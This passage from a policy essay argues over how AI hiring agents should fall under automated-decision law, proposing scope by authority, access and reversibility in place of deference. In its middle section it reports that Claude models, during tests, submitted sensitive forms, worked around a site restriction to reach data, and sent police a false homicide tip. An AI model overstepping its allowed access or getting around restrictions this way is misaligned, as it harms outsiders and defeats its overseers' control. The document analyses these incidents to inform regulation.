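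Interrupting works well for code because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but a recruiter who stops the hiring agent after it has sent 300 rejections cannot easily take them back. About a third of users' interruptions supplied missing context or corrected something, but users also interrupted Claude because it was slow or had already done enough.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for complex ones, so people seem to be involved less often where there is more to judge. These are rough estimates, because Claude classified the actions and could not see any review outside the data.

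### Many steps and no single decision

Suppose the hiring agent takes six steps for each of a thousand candidates, such as opening a profile, checking a qualification and drafting a message. If the recruiter spent five seconds approving each step, she would need more than eight hours, and she would never judge a candidate as a whole.

Some of the agent's most important steps look like administration, and some of them don't concern any particular person. If the agent searches a job site for people with ten years of unbroken employment, it leaves out everyone who has taken a career break. Those people never become applicants, so nobody rejects them and no law requires the company to send them a notice. Later, the agent might offer interviews only in the next two days and close the file of anyone who does not reply.

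Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose candidates have to pass ten steps, and at each step women pass at 97 percent of the rate for men. A regulator who looked at any one step would probably call the difference trivial. Over all ten, the ratio is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

which is below the traditional warning level of 0.8. An influence test that examined each output separately could miss this entirely.

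*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a single company rarely builds and operates a whole agent system, so responsibility is often spread over many actions, actors and technical components. For example, the job site may supply the search, one vendor the language model and another the scheduling tool, and each company can claim that it made no decision.

A court could read "decision" broadly, as the EU's Court of Justice did when it treated a credit score as one, and treat everything from the first search to the final shortlist as a single decision about each candidate. The ICO has taken a step in this direction by recommending that organizations assess when an agent may "make or contribute to" a decision about someone, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. A broad reading would work for people who applied, but it would do less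 for people the search never found, since they may not know they were missed and the employer may not know who they are. An auditor could still compare the shortlist with the people available on the job site.

### Harm when nobody relies on an output

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data. In one case, a model performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages sent police a false tip about an unsolved homicide (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases minimal. *Anthropic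 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

Nobody had to follow bad advice for these things to happen. A false tip can take up investigators' time even if they never believe it. The laws on automated decisions would not cover these cases even if letting the model act unattended counted as deference by Anthropic, because submitting a form is not a significant decision about someone.

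A hiring agent could do similar damage. If it emailed a candidate's current employer to check a reference, the candidate might lose that job, whatever the recruiter later decided about the new one. Anthropic's cases show that an agent can affect outsiders before anyone has an output to defer to, though they don't establish how often customers' agents do anything like this.

### When following the system is reasonable

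As AI systems improve, deference also becomes less useful for deciding which ones to regulate. If agents choose better employees than recruiters do, most employers have good reason to delegate. A regulator might then measure deference at a hundred companies and find it at ninety-eight. It would be easier to cover every tool that selects job candidates, without measuring deference. The law would still cover the right tools, but it would identify them by what they are used for instead of by whether people defer to them.

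Better systems also weaken one of the main reasons for requiring human review, which is that people catch errors. In *The ADM moment* (November 2026), Min, a privacy lawyer, argued that this does not undermine the whole case for human involvement. Min argued that the case for the kind of oversight the AI Act requires will become less persuasive as AI becomes more accurate than people, but that privacy law's rules on automated decisions rest on self-determination and so hold however accurate the machine is. On this view, a candidate has the same claim against an agent that is right 99 percent of the time as against one that is right 60 percent of the time.

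Min's argument is a good reason to keep regulating agents that outperform recruiters, but a less convincing reason to require a recruiter. The self-determination at stake is presumably the candidate's, and having a recruiter read her file gives her no more control over her data. Rights to be notified, to opt out and to contest the result help her more directly. If self-determination is the goal, the law can grant those rights whenever no human makes the decision, without assuming that a human would have decided better.

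Min also argues that only privacy law can properly deal with agents, because AI statutes control which systems enter the market, while privacy law applies each time someone processes personal data. That is an advantage with software that may behave differently on every task. But Min overstates the contrast, because the AI Act also imposes duties on employers that use high-risk systems, and Nannini and colleagues discuss when changes in an agent's behavior after sale could amount to a "substantial modification" under the Act. Privacy law also does not cover an agent that deletes a company's designs or wastes a police department's time without using anyone's personal data. It should apply often to agents used in hiring, however, and Min notes that European data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the focus of their coordinated enforcement in 2027.

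### Scope by authority, access and reversibility

Lawmakers could close some of these gaps by basing scope partly on facts other than deference. No single fact closes all of them.

| Scope depends on | Gap it mainly closes | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Authority the employer grants | Thousands of steps with no single decision | Routine approvals, and actions nobody authorized |
| What the agent can access | Harm when nobody relies on an output | Unfair use of data the agent needs |
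| Whether actions are reversible | Routine approvals, in part | Small reversible steps that add up |
| Deference or a capability threshold | Deference too common to sort systems | Less capable models with wide access |

Authority here means what an agent may do without a person approving each action. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on software requirements, recommends that teams state what an agent may do and how closely people will oversee it. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) distinguishes among the authority to carry out a task, to divide it into parts, to start it, and to change how people and AI work together. A law could cover any employer that authorizes software to reject candidates or choose whom to contact. The number of steps the software takes would not matter, because the employer grants the authority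 once. An inspector could also check the agent's permissions before it contacted anyone, which is much easier than measuring deference.

An employer could try to avoid regulation by keeping a formal approval step, so the law should treat a standing permission, a "don't ask again" setting or a single click that sends 872 rejections as a grant of authority to the system. This rule would not cover a recruiter who approves each rejection separately but spends only two seconds on each. A regulator would still need older methods, such as planted errors, to test whether she defers to the system. Defining scope by authority therefore replaces the deference test fully at Level 5 but only partly at Level 4.

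Limiting an agent's authority on paper also doesn't limit what it can do. Blycha and colleagues argue that technical controls can fix what an agent reaches but cannot establish the legal authority under which it acts. The October cases show the opposite problem, since the model had the means to do things Anthropic had not intended, and did them. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The ICO takes a similar view of personal data. Its list of risks, quoted in *Mind The Gap* (2026), includes giving a system access to more than it needs.

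A scope rule based on access could cover any agent able to send messages, spend money or change records outside the organization that runs it. It would have applied to tests on live websites whether or not anyone relied on the results. It would also cover an agent that only orders office lunches, so the duties for low-risk uses would have to be light. But it would not cover a hiring agent that ranks people unfairly if the agent can open only the candidates' files and one internal database.

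Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could save people's attention for the few actions that matter most. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible, but nearly half the sample was software engineering. A hiring agent that takes 6,000 steps and sends a final answer to each of a thousand candidates would need approval for a sixth of its steps. Fewer requests may not be enough either, since Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. And although an employer can change a search filter at any time, doing so does not help the people it excluded once someone else has the job.

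A legislature could also combine deference with a capability threshold, such as those California and the EU set for training computation. The law should then apply to any system that meets either condition. It would cover the hiring spreadsheet because people defer to it, and a very powerful model even if every user checks its work. Requiring both conditions would exclude the spreadsheet, however closely recruiters followed it. The threshold would still separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones if people came to defer to nearly all of them. It would probably not have singled out Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false tip, which is one of Anthropic's smaller models. That case depended more on access to live websites than on unusual ability.

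Much of the information for such rules could come from an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Nannini and colleagues consider compiling a complete inventory of this kind to be a developer's basic task under EU law. A developer can prepare most of it before sale, but it becomes outdated when an employer connects the agent to something new. Feng and colleagues would require a developer to renew an agent's certificate after a change in the agent's tools or environment. For a hiring agent, the employer would have to report the change, because the developer may not know, for example, that the agent can now send email.
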